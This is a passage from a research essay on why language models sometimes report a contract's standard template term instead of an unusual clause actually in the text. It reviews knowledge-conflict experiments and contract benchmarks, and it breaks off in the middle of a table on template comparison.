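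Barman and colleagues also proved that adjusting the threshold cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose a system gives each word a score f by projecting its embedding onto a fixed direction, and accepts the word if the score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose too that the lure's embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings of the listed words x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then the lure's score is the same weighted average of their scores:

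f(lure) = a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + …

If every listed word scores at least τ, so does their average, and the system accepts the lure. A threshold strict enough to exclude the lure also excludes at least one listed word. Real lures only approximate the average of their lists, and the proof allows for a small discrepancy.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), treated the same 58.3% as a striking match for a human rate of about 55%. But 55% is how often Roediger and McDermott's participants *recalled* the lure unprompted. The embedding test more closely resembles recognition, in which people judge whether a given word was on the list, and they accepted considerably more lures on that task. The embedding rate also changes with the threshold. Lures passed much more often than unrelated words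 across a wide range of thresholds, which is the firmer finding.

Keyword search avoids the error because it looks for the words themselves. It accepted no lures in Barman and colleagues' tests, but its results agreed with those of a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. A manager who searched for "end the contract early" could miss a clause that uses the word "terminate".

For contracts, the likely danger is confusion between near-identical clauses. "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice" and "The Customer may terminate on 7 days' notice" have similar meanings, so their embeddings are probably close. If a company stores hundreds of agreements in one database, a search for the hotel's termination clause could return the clause from another agreement. The model would then accurately report the standard term from the wrong document, much as Bower and colleagues' students moved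 details from the dentist to the doctor. Barman and colleagues did not test clauses. A system that searches only within the named agreement would avoid this error.

### A lost trace or an unread text

People in the psychology experiments answered from memory, without the story, office or list in front of them. The chatbot in the hotel example still has the agreement in its context when it answers. Barman and colleagues give this difference as their main explanation for why Qwen2.5-7B rejected lures that people accept. Inside the model, the lure was hard to tell apart from the listed words, but the model could compare it with the list itself.

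When the document is visible to the model, template override resembles an experienced lawyer answering from habit with the contract on the desk more than it resembles forgetting. In the terms of fuzzy-trace theory, the verbatim record is intact, but the person or model fails to use it. Knowledge-conflict experiments provide some evidence that this happens.

The comparison with the lawyer is also limited, because a model doesn't choose whether to look at the text. As Cao and colleagues explain, its attention mechanism compares the model's current state with every earlier piece of the text and takes in a mixture, weighted by how well each piece matches. The clause can be in that mixture and still have too little influence on the answer. Matching by similarity may also be why crowded contexts produced human-like confusions in GPT-4.1.

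This distinction affects which findings about people are likely to carry over to models. Delay should not affect a model that has the document in its context, because the text remains available, but similar documents might affect it a great deal. The experiments on scripts suggest that if the manager pastes five other services agreements into the same conversation, the model will more often attribute their terms to the hotel's agreement. A tester could check this by asking the same question with and without the other agreements. The distinction also affects the remedy, since a person who has forgotten the wording has to reread the document, while a model that still has the text may only need a procedure that makes it use the relevant clause.

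Some systems do lose the wording. When a conversation outgrows the space available, the software may replace earlier messages with a summary, and an assistant that works through many files may keep only notes on each. Suppose the hotel's agreement survives only as "a cleaning contract with the usual provisions on fees, confidentiality and termination on notice". The notes preserve the gist but omit the restriction to the customer and the 7 days. A model that answers from them is in much the same position as Bartlett's readers, and its most likely reconstruction is the default term. None of the word-list studies tested summaries, so this is an inference from the human research. An easy test would be to ask about the same off-template clauses twice, once with the full agreement in the context and once with only a summary.

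## What decides whether a model follows the document or its training

On the simplest account, two quantities decide whether a model reports the hotel's termination clause or the template. One is how strongly the model expected the default before it read the clause. The other is how strongly the clause then counts against the default. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

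log (final odds for the default) = log (prior odds for the default) + log (evidence ratio)

The evidence ratio is the probability of the clause's words if the default is the right answer, divided by their probability if the actual term is the right answer. A clause that favours the actual term has a ratio below 1, so the logarithm of the ratio is negative.

Suppose again that the genre makes mutual termination 20 times as likely as customer-only termination, which contributes +3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). If the clause favours the customer-only reading by 200 to 1, it contributes −5.3. The sum is −2.3, so the odds are 10 to 1 against mutual termination, a probability of about 9%. If the clause favours the customer-only reading by only 10 to 1, it contributes −2.3. The sum is then +0.7, which makes mutual termination twice as likely as customer-only termination, even though the latter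 is the actual term.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation is only illustrative. For a careful reader, the clause settles the matter, so the true ratio is far more extreme than 200 to 1. For a model, the evidence term represents how much the clause actually influences the answer, which nobody can work out from the contract alone. The calculation is useful because it separates two causes of an override: a very strong expectation and a clause with too little influence.

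*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same sum to describe how models learn from examples in a prompt. The evidence grows with the number of examples, though less than proportionally, whereas a contract usually states a term only once.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured something close to the two terms. They gave models problems together with a proposed answer, which came from a user or from a tool such as a calculator. They had already measured how probable each model found that answer unaided. Their formula adds a weight, w, to the prior:

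final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + evidence

For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule exactly, w is 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so the models gave their prior expectations less weight than Bayes' rule does. If w were 0.5 in the hotel example, even the weak clause would outweigh the model's expectation. The sum would be 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8, and the probability of the default would fall from 67% to 31%.

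But the evidence term in these experiments did not reflect careful checking. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when judging them separately. By analogy, a model might confirm that only the customer can terminate and still give the default terms when it summarises the agreement. Kawada and Kellis tested proposed answers to problems, not documents, so their weights and this failure may not apply to contracts.

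Reading more text can also weaken a prior. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) tracked how much models relied on the general frequency of words as they read 200 Wikipedia passages. This reliance fell quickly as the models read more coherent text, then levelled off. A genre prior may behave differently, because each standard clause the model reads makes the type of document more certain.

### Why early and later experiments disagreed

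Longpre and colleagues (2021) gave a model an altered passage saying that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model answered Germany. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) puts the share of answers in these experiments that came from training rather than the passage at about 47%.

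That figure is a later summary, and the original results depend heavily on how familiar the question was. Longpre and colleagues trained a model on a large set of search questions, then looked at its answers that matched either the original answer or the document's. The original answer made up 29.5% of these on questions from the model's training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The last figure doesn't necessarily show careful reading, because the model may never have known the original answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio reveals little in such cases.

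Larger models more often kept the answer they had learned in training. On familiar questions, the share of such answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Models trained with less relevant passages were also more likely to ignore the passage in the test, presumably because the training passages had often not helped them answer.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They asked each model a question and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept a pair only if each passage clearly supported its answer and the model gave the same answer again when shown its own passage. When a model saw two passages against its original answer and none for it, ChatGPT kept that answer in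 3.7% of the cases where it chose a side, GPT-4 in 8.9% and Google's PaLM2 in 15.8%. Jeripity Venkata's summary of the study, that models follow the document about 96% of the time, fits ChatGPT better than the other two.

The most likely explanation for the gap is the coherence of the altered passage. When Xie and colleagues tried the older method of swapping names on their own models, the models again tended to keep their trained answers, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. In one altered sentence, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The edit had replaced the name but left a clue to the original beside it. The surrounding facts were probably more of a problem than the grammar, since graders in the 2021 study found 84% of the swapped names grammatical in their place, against 98% of the originals.

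The fluent passages differed in other ways too. One, which claimed that Néma was the capital of France, was longer than a bare statement, repeated the claim, and supported it by citing the government's website and mentioning a royal palace in Néma. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) made all 31 of their models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But simple repetition also had a large effect. When the text stated the false capital twice instead of once, models in the Pythia family chose it 85% to 97% of the time. Coherence probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has separated its effect from those of length, repetition and argument.

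Passages also vary in how implausible they are. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in passages accompanying 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, changing them by controlled amounts. In one case, the correct passage gave a maximum daily dose of 30 mg for a drug, while GPT-4o's answer without the passage was 20 mg. The model accepted both the correct 30 mg and an altered figure of 45 mg. When the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg.

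Across the whole set, models followed the passage less often when its figure was further from the expected one and when they were more confident in the answer they gave without the passage. For each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even very confident models often followed the passage.

Wu and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the passage was right and the model's answer without it was wrong. These cases are the most similar to questions about a contract, which is normally right about its own terms. The six models kept their wrong answer in only 4.1% to 7.4% of these cases.

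### Earlier answers and explicit instructions

Jeripity Venkata's own experiments tested how a model responds when it has already answered, and when the prompt tells it which source to use. The main set had 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, split into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Each question came with one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director.

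In the simplest condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In another, the model first answered the question unaided, and its answer stayed in the conversation. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. A further test on 100 questions changed only the instructions, which were either to answer only from the document or to use the model's own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the answer from the false sentence.

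| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

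When the sentence stood alone, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even on famous subjects. Llama followed it 94.7% of the time on obscure subjects and 72.0% on famous ones. Some of its refusals were sensible. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

These results also bear on the role of coherence. The false sentences were as short as the altered statements that earlier models resisted, and they offered no argument. But they stood alone, so no surrounding text hinted at the true answer. The absence of such clues may matter more than fluent elaboration, though this is only an inference because the experiments did not vary coherence.

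Models followed the false sentence less often after an earlier answer, though for some models this depended on how the answer entered the conversation. When the user's message only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. The rate fell to 84.0% when the answer stood in the conversation as the model's own. For the two open models, a reminder alone lowered the rate, to 80.2% for DeepSeek and 70.0% for Llama. DeepSeek's low figures in the table are hard to interpret because about a quarter of its replies after its own answer gave neither the false answer nor the original one.

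The subject's fame mattered mainly after the model had committed to an answer. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, although Gemini's effect disappeared under some ways of counting unclear replies. Page views are a proxy for how often the subject appeared in training, not a measure of whether the model had learned the answer. Unaided, the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly. A model that followed the false sentence about an obscure subject may have learned little that contradicted it.

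The instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the sentence almost every time. The three closed commercial models followed the sentence in 6% to 12% of cases when told to use their own knowledge, and the two open models did so in 51% to 71%.

The sentence-alone condition is reassuring for the hotel's manager, because pasting in an agreement and asking about it is much the same procedure. But suppose the manager first asks whether cleaning companies can usually end a contract early, gets the answer "yes, on 30 days' notice", and only then pastes in the agreement. That conversation looks more like the condition with an earlier answer, except that a true statement about contracts in general allows for exceptions, so the model can follow the agreement without contradicting its earlier answer. Whether the general answer makes an override more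 likely is untested.

### What the question requires

Instructing a model to use only the document does not always work well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the contradictory facts the same and varied the task. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge, report both views, or answer from two passages that disagreed.

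Passages that contradicted the models' beliefs made little difference when the models only had to copy from them. When the models had to answer in their own words or draw an inference from the passage, all six did worse on passages that contradicted their beliefs, even though they were instructed to ignore those beliefs. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, which scored about 31 points lower on the least plausible contradictions than on passages consistent with its beliefs.

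Different tasks may explain why this seems to clash with the perfect results under Jeripity Venkata's document-only instruction. When asked who directed a film, the model could nearly copy the answer from a sentence naming the director. The passages in Sun and colleagues' test needed more interpretation. If so, the risk grows as the document's wording becomes less similar to the answer.

Questions about contracts vary in the same way. Answering "What notice must the customer give?" is close to copying, because the hotel's clause contains "7 days". Answering the manager's question, "Who can terminate, and how?", requires checking that the clause names only the customer and that no other clause gives the supplier a similar right. The genre template should therefore be more likely to override the contract on the manager's question. This prediction is untested, but a tester could easily check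 it by asking both questions about the same agreements.

Telling models to ignore the document did not fully work either. When GPT-5.2 was asked to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. The commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's study were better at resisting the document, perhaps because the prompt warned them that it might contain errors.

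The same problem can affect the grading of a test. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people mark the same free-text answers against the correct answer for each passage. On a standard scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the people scored 0.90 with each other and 0.79 with the model. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that correctly repeated a passage's absurd advice on toothache, because the advice was dangerous. A grader that has the same expectations about contracts as the tested model might likewise mark "only the customer may terminate" as an error, even when the contract says so. Testers who use a model to grade contract answers should have a person check some of the marks on terms that depart from the template.

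The wording of the question can matter as much as the task. Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the same capitals in five ways after the same false statement. One model, Qwen3-14B, never gave the true capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer form, but gave it 95% of the time when asked to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This is probably because "of course" signals common knowledge.

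The manager's equivalent would be "What's the usual notice period in this agreement?", where "usual" encourages the model to give a typical notice period. "What notice period does the termination clause set?" directs it to the contract's text. Nobody has measured how much this wording matters for contracts. The effect may be smaller in practice than in this experiment, which had open models of up to 32 billion parameters continue raw text without the normal chat format.

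The same experiments show that it is risky to describe any model as generally following the document or generally following its training. Larger models tended to favour memorised answers, but further training after the initial stage raised that tendency by an average of 20.9 points in one group of models and lowered it by 12.7 in another. Memorised answers were harder to override for more frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest model tested.

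### From a false capital to an unusual clause

All these studies used facts about named people, places and things, or problems with definite answers, and most put the contradiction in a short, direct statement. In a 40-page services agreement, an unusual termination right may appear only once, in the same tone as everything around it. Both terms of the log-odds sum could therefore differ for a contract.

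A model's prior is probably weaker for a genre default than for a famous fact. It can be almost certain that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but "either party may terminate" is only a common arrangement. Models in the ClashEval experiments followed passages more readily when they were less certain, so a document should correct a genre default more easily. For the same reason, defaults should override the document most often on the terms that vary least between contracts. A tester could check this by comparing how often the default overrides each term with how consistently the model gives that default when the document is withheld.

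Augenstein reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time than about facts that never change. Contract terms change from one document to the next, so models might also be hard to persuade about them. However, Jeripity Venkata studied mostly stable facts and found no relation between models' resistance and how often editors revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Neither study directly addresses terms that vary between documents rather than over time.

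The evidence term is harder to judge. Augenstein's group found that models make more use of text that is assertive, direct and similar to the question, as the hotel's clause is. But the group also found that models are less faithful to long contexts, which makes them less likely to follow a clause deep in a long agreement. The clause's position may add to the problem. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a false statement about a country's capital among statements about other countries' capitals, and small models followed the false statement least often when it was in the middle.

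The most worrying result for contract readers is Xie and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT was much less likely to abandon its original answer when the opposing passage gave no argument. They gave the model one passage supporting its original answer and one opposing it, and it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. That share fell to 18.8% when they cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer and left the supporting passage whole. Cutting down the supporting passage instead made almost no difference.

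An unusual clause is also a short statement surrounded by longer, more familiar text. But the comparison is close only if the familiar text supports the default on the same point. The hotel agreement's clauses on fees and confidentiality are standard, but they don't cover who may terminate it. The agreement therefore falls somewhere between a document on its own, which recent models almost always follow, and a mixture of conflicting passages, where they often answer from their training. These experiments don't show which of the two it resembles more.

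Some contracts mix altered terms with standard wording. Drafters who change a termination clause may leave a standard phrase elsewhere, such as a payment clause that applies "if either party terminates this Agreement". The phrase doesn't grant a right to terminate, only describes what follows if somebody does. But it could act as a leftover clue to the usual answer, like the Washington Monument in the altered sentence about London. If so, models should override an unusual clause more often when such a phrase remains, even though a lawyer would see no contradiction. A tester could add the phrase to half of the off-template agreements and compare the override rates.

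Extra documents could also weaken the clause's influence, though the resulting errors may not be overrides. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to a correct one, Claude Opus followed the correct document 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%. It wrongly gave its prior answer 6.7% of the time, up from 4.2%, and gave an answer that matched neither the document nor its prior 15.5% of the time, up from 5.7%. If the same holds for contracts, a manager who pastes in a whole folder of agreements should expect more mistakes of both kinds, with the default accounting for a minority of the increase.

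A contract also gives the model no good reason to doubt it, unlike a false sentence about a film. Asking about "this agreement" amounts to an instruction to use the document, and such instructions had the strongest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. The evidence suggests that a recent model will usually answer correctly when the agreement is short, the clause is plainly worded, and the question is direct. It gives much less reason to expect a correct answer when the agreement is long or the model has to infer the answer.

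## Contracts that depart from standard terms

Four studies tested models on real contracts, so they are closer to the hotel's problem than the experiments on false facts. They measured how much models assume about a contract, where those assumptions are wrong, and what kinds of mistakes models make when given the text. None counted how often a model answered with the standard term when the contract it was given had an unusual but valid clause.

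### Website terms that favour the consumer

The oldest of the four, *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Kolt, 2022), tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Kolt wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the terms of service of 20 of the most visited American websites, ten for each site. GPT-3 could not process a whole document, so each question came with an excerpt that contained the answer. The excerpts averaged about 450 words. GPT-3 answered 154 questions correctly (77%) with the excerpts and 121 (60.5%) without them. The second score was not much better than the 55% it would have scored by always answering "no".

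Its accuracy depended heavily on whom the term favoured.

| Term favours | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 110 | 92 (83.6%) |
| Neither side | 45 | 35 (77.8%) |
| The consumer | 45 | 27 (60.0%) |

The 95% Wilson intervals for GPT-3's accuracy are 76% to 89% on terms that favour the company and 45% to 73% on terms that favour the consumer. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the ten questions about each website are not fully independent. It remained when Kolt controlled for the excerpt's length and readability, its similarity to the question, and whether the question named the company. Six of the ten mistakes GPT-3 made with the most confidence were about terms that favour the consumer.

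Kolt suggests that the model may have an anti-consumer bias and offers three possible explanations. Company lawyers write most terms of service, so the training data tend to favor companies. The rest of each excerpt usually favors the company too. Alternatively, the questions about consumer-friendly terms may have been harder in ways that the controls missed.

The training-data explanation is close to a genre prior. If most terms of service favour the company, a term that favours the consumer will often depart from the template, and a model that relies on the template will get it wrong. But the two explanations differ on some terms. Many websites let users close an account at any time, so that right is standard even though it favours the consumer. A fee for closing the account would favour the company but be unusual.

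| Term in the document | Prediction from anti-consumer bias | Prediction from a genre prior |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the consumer, standard | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Favours the consumer, unusual | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Favours the company, unusual | Right answer | Wrong answer |

Kolt sorted the terms by whom they favoured, not by how usual they were, so his results can't fill in this table, and his examples of confident mistakes give only a hint. Asked whether any exception would allow a user to copy a Disney product, GPT-3 answered no, though the terms allowed copying with Disney's consent. It also answered that Google would not help a user whose content somebody had taken without permission. Both terms are fairly ordinary. Licences often permit things "with prior consent", and large platforms usually have a procedure for copyright complaints. Detailed knowledge of the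 genre should therefore have produced the right answers. The mistakes would fit a much cruder expectation that terms of service refuse whatever the user wants, but this expectation is hard to distinguish from the bias Kolt describes.

GPT-3's answers without the contract excerpts could help show whether a genre prior caused the errors. If it did, GPT-3 should have scored below 50% on questions about the consumer-friendly terms without the excerpts, and mostly repeated the same wrong answers once it had them. Kolt's published results give the score without excerpts only for all 200 questions together, so this explanation remains plausible but untested.

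Another result suggests that the excerpts influenced GPT-3's answers less than they should have. Rewriting the questions in stiffer language lowered accuracy to 68.5%, but Kolt found no relation between performance and the length or readability of the excerpt. He suggests that the question had an outsized effect because it came last in the prompt. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

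### Predicting a clause the model cannot see

Arbel and Hoffman measured models' expectations much more thoroughly. They took three contracts from recent American lawsuits, removed one clause from each, and wrote a dispute that the missing clause would settle. People and models read the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes.

In one dispute, a talent agency claims its commission on a concert that the artist cancelled after a fall. The hidden clause entitles the agency to the commission unless the agency's gross negligence caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker accepts a $60,000 settlement without telling the lawyers he hired the day before, and the hidden clause entitles them to their full percentage. In the last, a tea company tells its supplier to expect demand for 110,000 extra bottles and later refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the supplier bill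 for stock it holds because of either a forecast or an order.

Random guessing would score 25%. The 465 members of the public averaged 55%, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%. Six models, each run 20 times, averaged 88.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right, and the weakest, GLM 5.1, scored 70%.

Lawyers did worse than the public on the bottle example, mostly because they answered that only a signed purchase order could oblige the tea company to pay. Arbel and Hoffman think this is very likely the default in the industry, and that legal training drew the lawyers towards it and away from the deal in front of them. Like the chatbot in the hotel example, the lawyers substituted the standard term for the actual one, but their mistake was more excusable because they could not see the clause.

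With the same contract, the models correctly decided in 84 of 120 runs that the tea company had to pay, but they got the price wrong in all 84. The hidden clause allowed either current prices or the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 81 of the runs, the model chose the fixed price printed in the contract's first section. Arbel and Hoffman suspect the models chose this price because it was conspicuous. If so, the error came from another passage in the document and not from the genre, even though the models agreed almost unanimously. A tester who sees many models give the same wrong answer should check the rest of the document before blaming a template.

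### Removing and reversing the contract

The models could have answered correctly by using the contract, knowledge of similar contracts, or clues in the questions. In Arbel and Hoffman's title-only test, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models kept 43 of their 63 percentage points above chance, or about two-thirds. This matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that general expectations account for two-thirds of the models' success and the language of the particular contract for one-third.

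The average hides a large difference between the contracts. For the lawyers' fee and the bottles, the models did just as well without the contract as with it. Without the concert contract, their performance fell almost to the level of guessing, presumably because that deal was less typical of its kind.

In a third version, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help rewrite each contract so that it favoured the other side. They kept the questions and answer options the same, and accuracy was 60%. They do not say whether they reversed the answer key. If they did, 60% of the models' answers matched the rewritten contract; if not, 60% matched the original. They later use about 60% as their estimate of accuracy on deals that go against the grain, which makes sense only if they reversed the key. On that assumption, up to 40% of answers may have stayed with the original deal, and Arbel and Hoffman do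 call the models "excessively obstinate" here.

In a larger test, Arbel and Hoffman collected 145 newly filed agreements and asked three models yes-or-no questions about who should win a dispute over a hidden clause. They tested each model on hard disputes, meaning those that the other two models mostly got wrong without the contract. A model that saw only the description of the dispute was right 26% of the time on these. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had an expectation and it was usually wrong. Seeing the rest of the contract raised accuracy to 49%, about the same as guessing.

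This definition of a hard dispute was chosen after the data had been seen. The paper's attempts to identify hard contracts in advance worked once, failed once, and showed no reliable benefit overall. This is discouraging for users because nobody yet has a dependable way to tell beforehand which contracts a model will misread by assuming standard terms.

### Standard and unusual clauses in 119 contracts

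As their main check on whether the results extend beyond three disputes, Arbel and Hoffman tested six models on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026. They hid one important clause in each contract and gave each model one attempt at a four-option question. The models were right 87.4% of the time. Memory of the particular contracts can't explain this, because two of the models had finished training before 112 of the contracts were filed, and they did as well on those 112 as on the whole set.

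Accuracy varied with how standardised the type of contract is.

| Type of contract or clause | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights | 67% |
| Indemnification provisions | 61% |

The six models' accuracy differed most between clauses that followed the market or legal default (93.6% correct) and clauses that departed from it (59.8%). Combined with the overall score, these rates imply about 97 standard clauses and 22 non-standard ones. Because the non-standard sample is small and the models tended to fail on the same clauses, the true rate for non-standard clauses could plausibly be 15 or 20 points higher or lower.

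All six models answered wrongly on the same five contracts, and in each of these the hidden clause reversed a conventional default. One was the licence that allowed sublicensing without consent. These five contracts account for 30 of the roughly 53 wrong answers on off-template clauses. On the other 17 or so contracts, the models were right about 77% of the time, so they could often work out an unusual term from the rest of the deal.

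The models tended to make the same mistakes. On two of the five contracts, all six chose the same wrong option, and on the other three at least four did. Across the whole set, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A manager who asks several chatbots the same question and trusts the majority is therefore less protected than the number of chatbots suggests. The models presumably learned largely the same defaults because they were trained on many of the same contracts.

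Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive because a model, not a lawyer, decided which clauses departed from the default. The method may also be circular. A model is likely to label a clause "unusual" if it would not have predicted the clause itself, and other models will fail to predict the same clauses. Some of the gap between 93.6% and 59.8% could come from this overlap. Having a few commercial lawyers label the same 119 clauses, without seeing the models' answers, would show how much.

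Arbel and Hoffman take the 59.8% score on clauses that reverse the default as evidence that models draw on the text of the particular deal, since a model that only recited boilerplate would score close to zero. Their argument is sound for the question they asked, which was how much can be inferred from a contract about a term it leaves out. But the clauses were hidden from the models, so the wrong answers are failed guesses and don't show a template overriding text that a model could see.

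If overrides are most common on the terms that vary least, the study still helps to show where they should occur. A visible but unusual clause should be most likely to be overridden in promissory notes, at 98%, even though models look most reliable on them. Indemnification provisions vary so much that a model has less of a default to fall back on. Its answers about them may be wrong more often, but the errors should be more scattered.

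### Errors with the whole contract in view

Yadav and Gurugubelli gave four models the full text of contracts from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 41 types of clause. Each model had to find each type of clause and state what it provided, or report that the contract had none. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with the experts' annotations. With three runs per contract, the audit covers 249,252 answers.

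The models misstated the content of 50.9% to 56.5% of the clauses they correctly found. The rate depended far more on the kind of claim than on the model.

| Kind of claim | Clause types | Content judged wrong, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric, such as a liability cap | 5 | 66.8% to 74.3% |
| Obligation or entitlement | 27 | 64.8% to 73.6% |
| Factual, such as the governing law | 3 | 36.0% to 46.9% |
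| Temporal, such as an end date | 6 | 29.0% to 35.1% |

Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute the numeric errors partly to priors, but the audit doesn't establish this. They argue that models have learned that liability caps are usually $5 million or $10 million, and that this knowledge overrides the instructions in the prompt. That would be template override on a large scale, in text the models could see. But the instructions told the models which clauses did not count as a given type and didn't warn against typical figures, so the models' failure to follow them is weak evidence of where the wrong figures came from. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, also missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses, whereas a learned expectation that every contract has a liability cap should have led it to find too many.

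The scoring was also strict, because the judge counted an answer as wrong if it left out any exception or condition in the experts' text. Between 62% and 71% of the content errors were mismatches of scope, where the answer covered a wider, narrower or different part of the provision than the experts' text did. Many of these answers were probably incomplete rather than invented. A single model made all the judgements, and no lawyer checked a sample of them. The results therefore do not show that models replace half of all contract terms with defaults.

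The remaining errors had a direction that differed between models. GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that the contract lacked (21.0% of its content errors), while Qwen3-32B tended to drop conditions that were there (23.7%). To compare models, Yadav and Gurugubelli subtract one share from the other:

Risk Direction Index = (% of errors that add a condition − % that omit one) ÷ 100

The index is +0.161 for GPT-5.2 and −0.202 for Qwen3-32B, although the two models have nearly the same overall error rate. The index can't separate template errors from others, because a template can cause omissions as well as additions. If a contract allows termination on 30 days' notice "except during the first year" and the model leaves out the exception, it has turned an unusual clause into the standard one.

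To tell whether models are relying on priors or misreading the contract, an analyst could check whether each wrong figure in such an audit is the most common one for that type of clause in the other 509 contracts. If wrong caps match the common amounts much more often than chance would predict, that would support the explanation from priors. If they are mostly other numbers from the same contract, as in the bottle dispute, the models are misreading.

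Roy Choudhury and colleagues also used visible text, but asked models to find faults in it. Their benchmark, CLAUSE, contains more than 7,500 altered versions of real contracts. A model inserted five types of fault: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistency. Each type had one version that conflicted with the rest of the contract and another that conflicted with the law. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the alterations and accepted 98.58% of them as genuine contradictions.

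In the simplest task, a model read an original or altered contract and said whether it contained any discrepancy. How often each model flagged a contract with no planted fault can be calculated from its published accuracy, precision (the share of flagged contracts that had a planted fault) and recall (the share of contracts with a planted fault that the model flagged). The table gives the rates for inconsistencies within the CUAD contracts, with this calculated rate in the last column.

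| Model | Flagged, fault planted | Flagged, no fault planted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.7% | about 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | about 88% |

Three of the four models flagged the untouched contracts more often than the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the study's combined measure of precision and recall, at around 63% to 65% for these contracts, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 66%. Real contracts contain flaws of their own, so some of the flags on the originals may have been justified. Even so, the models' flags were almost useless for determining whether someone had added a flaw.

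When the models had to point to the faulty passage and explain the fault, judges scored their explanations, on a scale of 0 to 5, at about 4 for clarity but mostly between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. They named the law that a clause violated in less than 14% of cases. All four models were small or ageing even when the study appeared in 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

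CLAUSE tests whether models detect defects, but an off-template term is usually not a defect. The hotel's termination clause contradicts neither the law nor the rest of the agreement. A strong genre prior might even help a model on CLAUSE, because planted faults often stand out from what such contracts normally contain. The benchmark does show that an open-ended request such as "Is anything wrong with this contract?" is a poor way to find an unusual clause, at least with these models.

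### Comparing the contract with its template

A more promising approach is to give the model the standard terms and ask where the contract differs from them. The model then has to compare the contract with an explicit template, instead of filling in the answer from unstated expectations about the genre.

The comparison relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A program or a person first breaks both the template and the contract into short statements, each about one point. The model then checks whether the contract entails each template statement. If it doesn't, the contract has changed, narrowed or left out a standard term. The model also checks whether the template entails each contract statement. If it doesn't, the contract has added or changed something. A person reads the clauses that fail either check.

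A check in one direction misses some departures. Suppose the template says, "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice."

| Clause in the contract | Does the contract entail the template? | Does the template entail the contract? |
|---|---|---|
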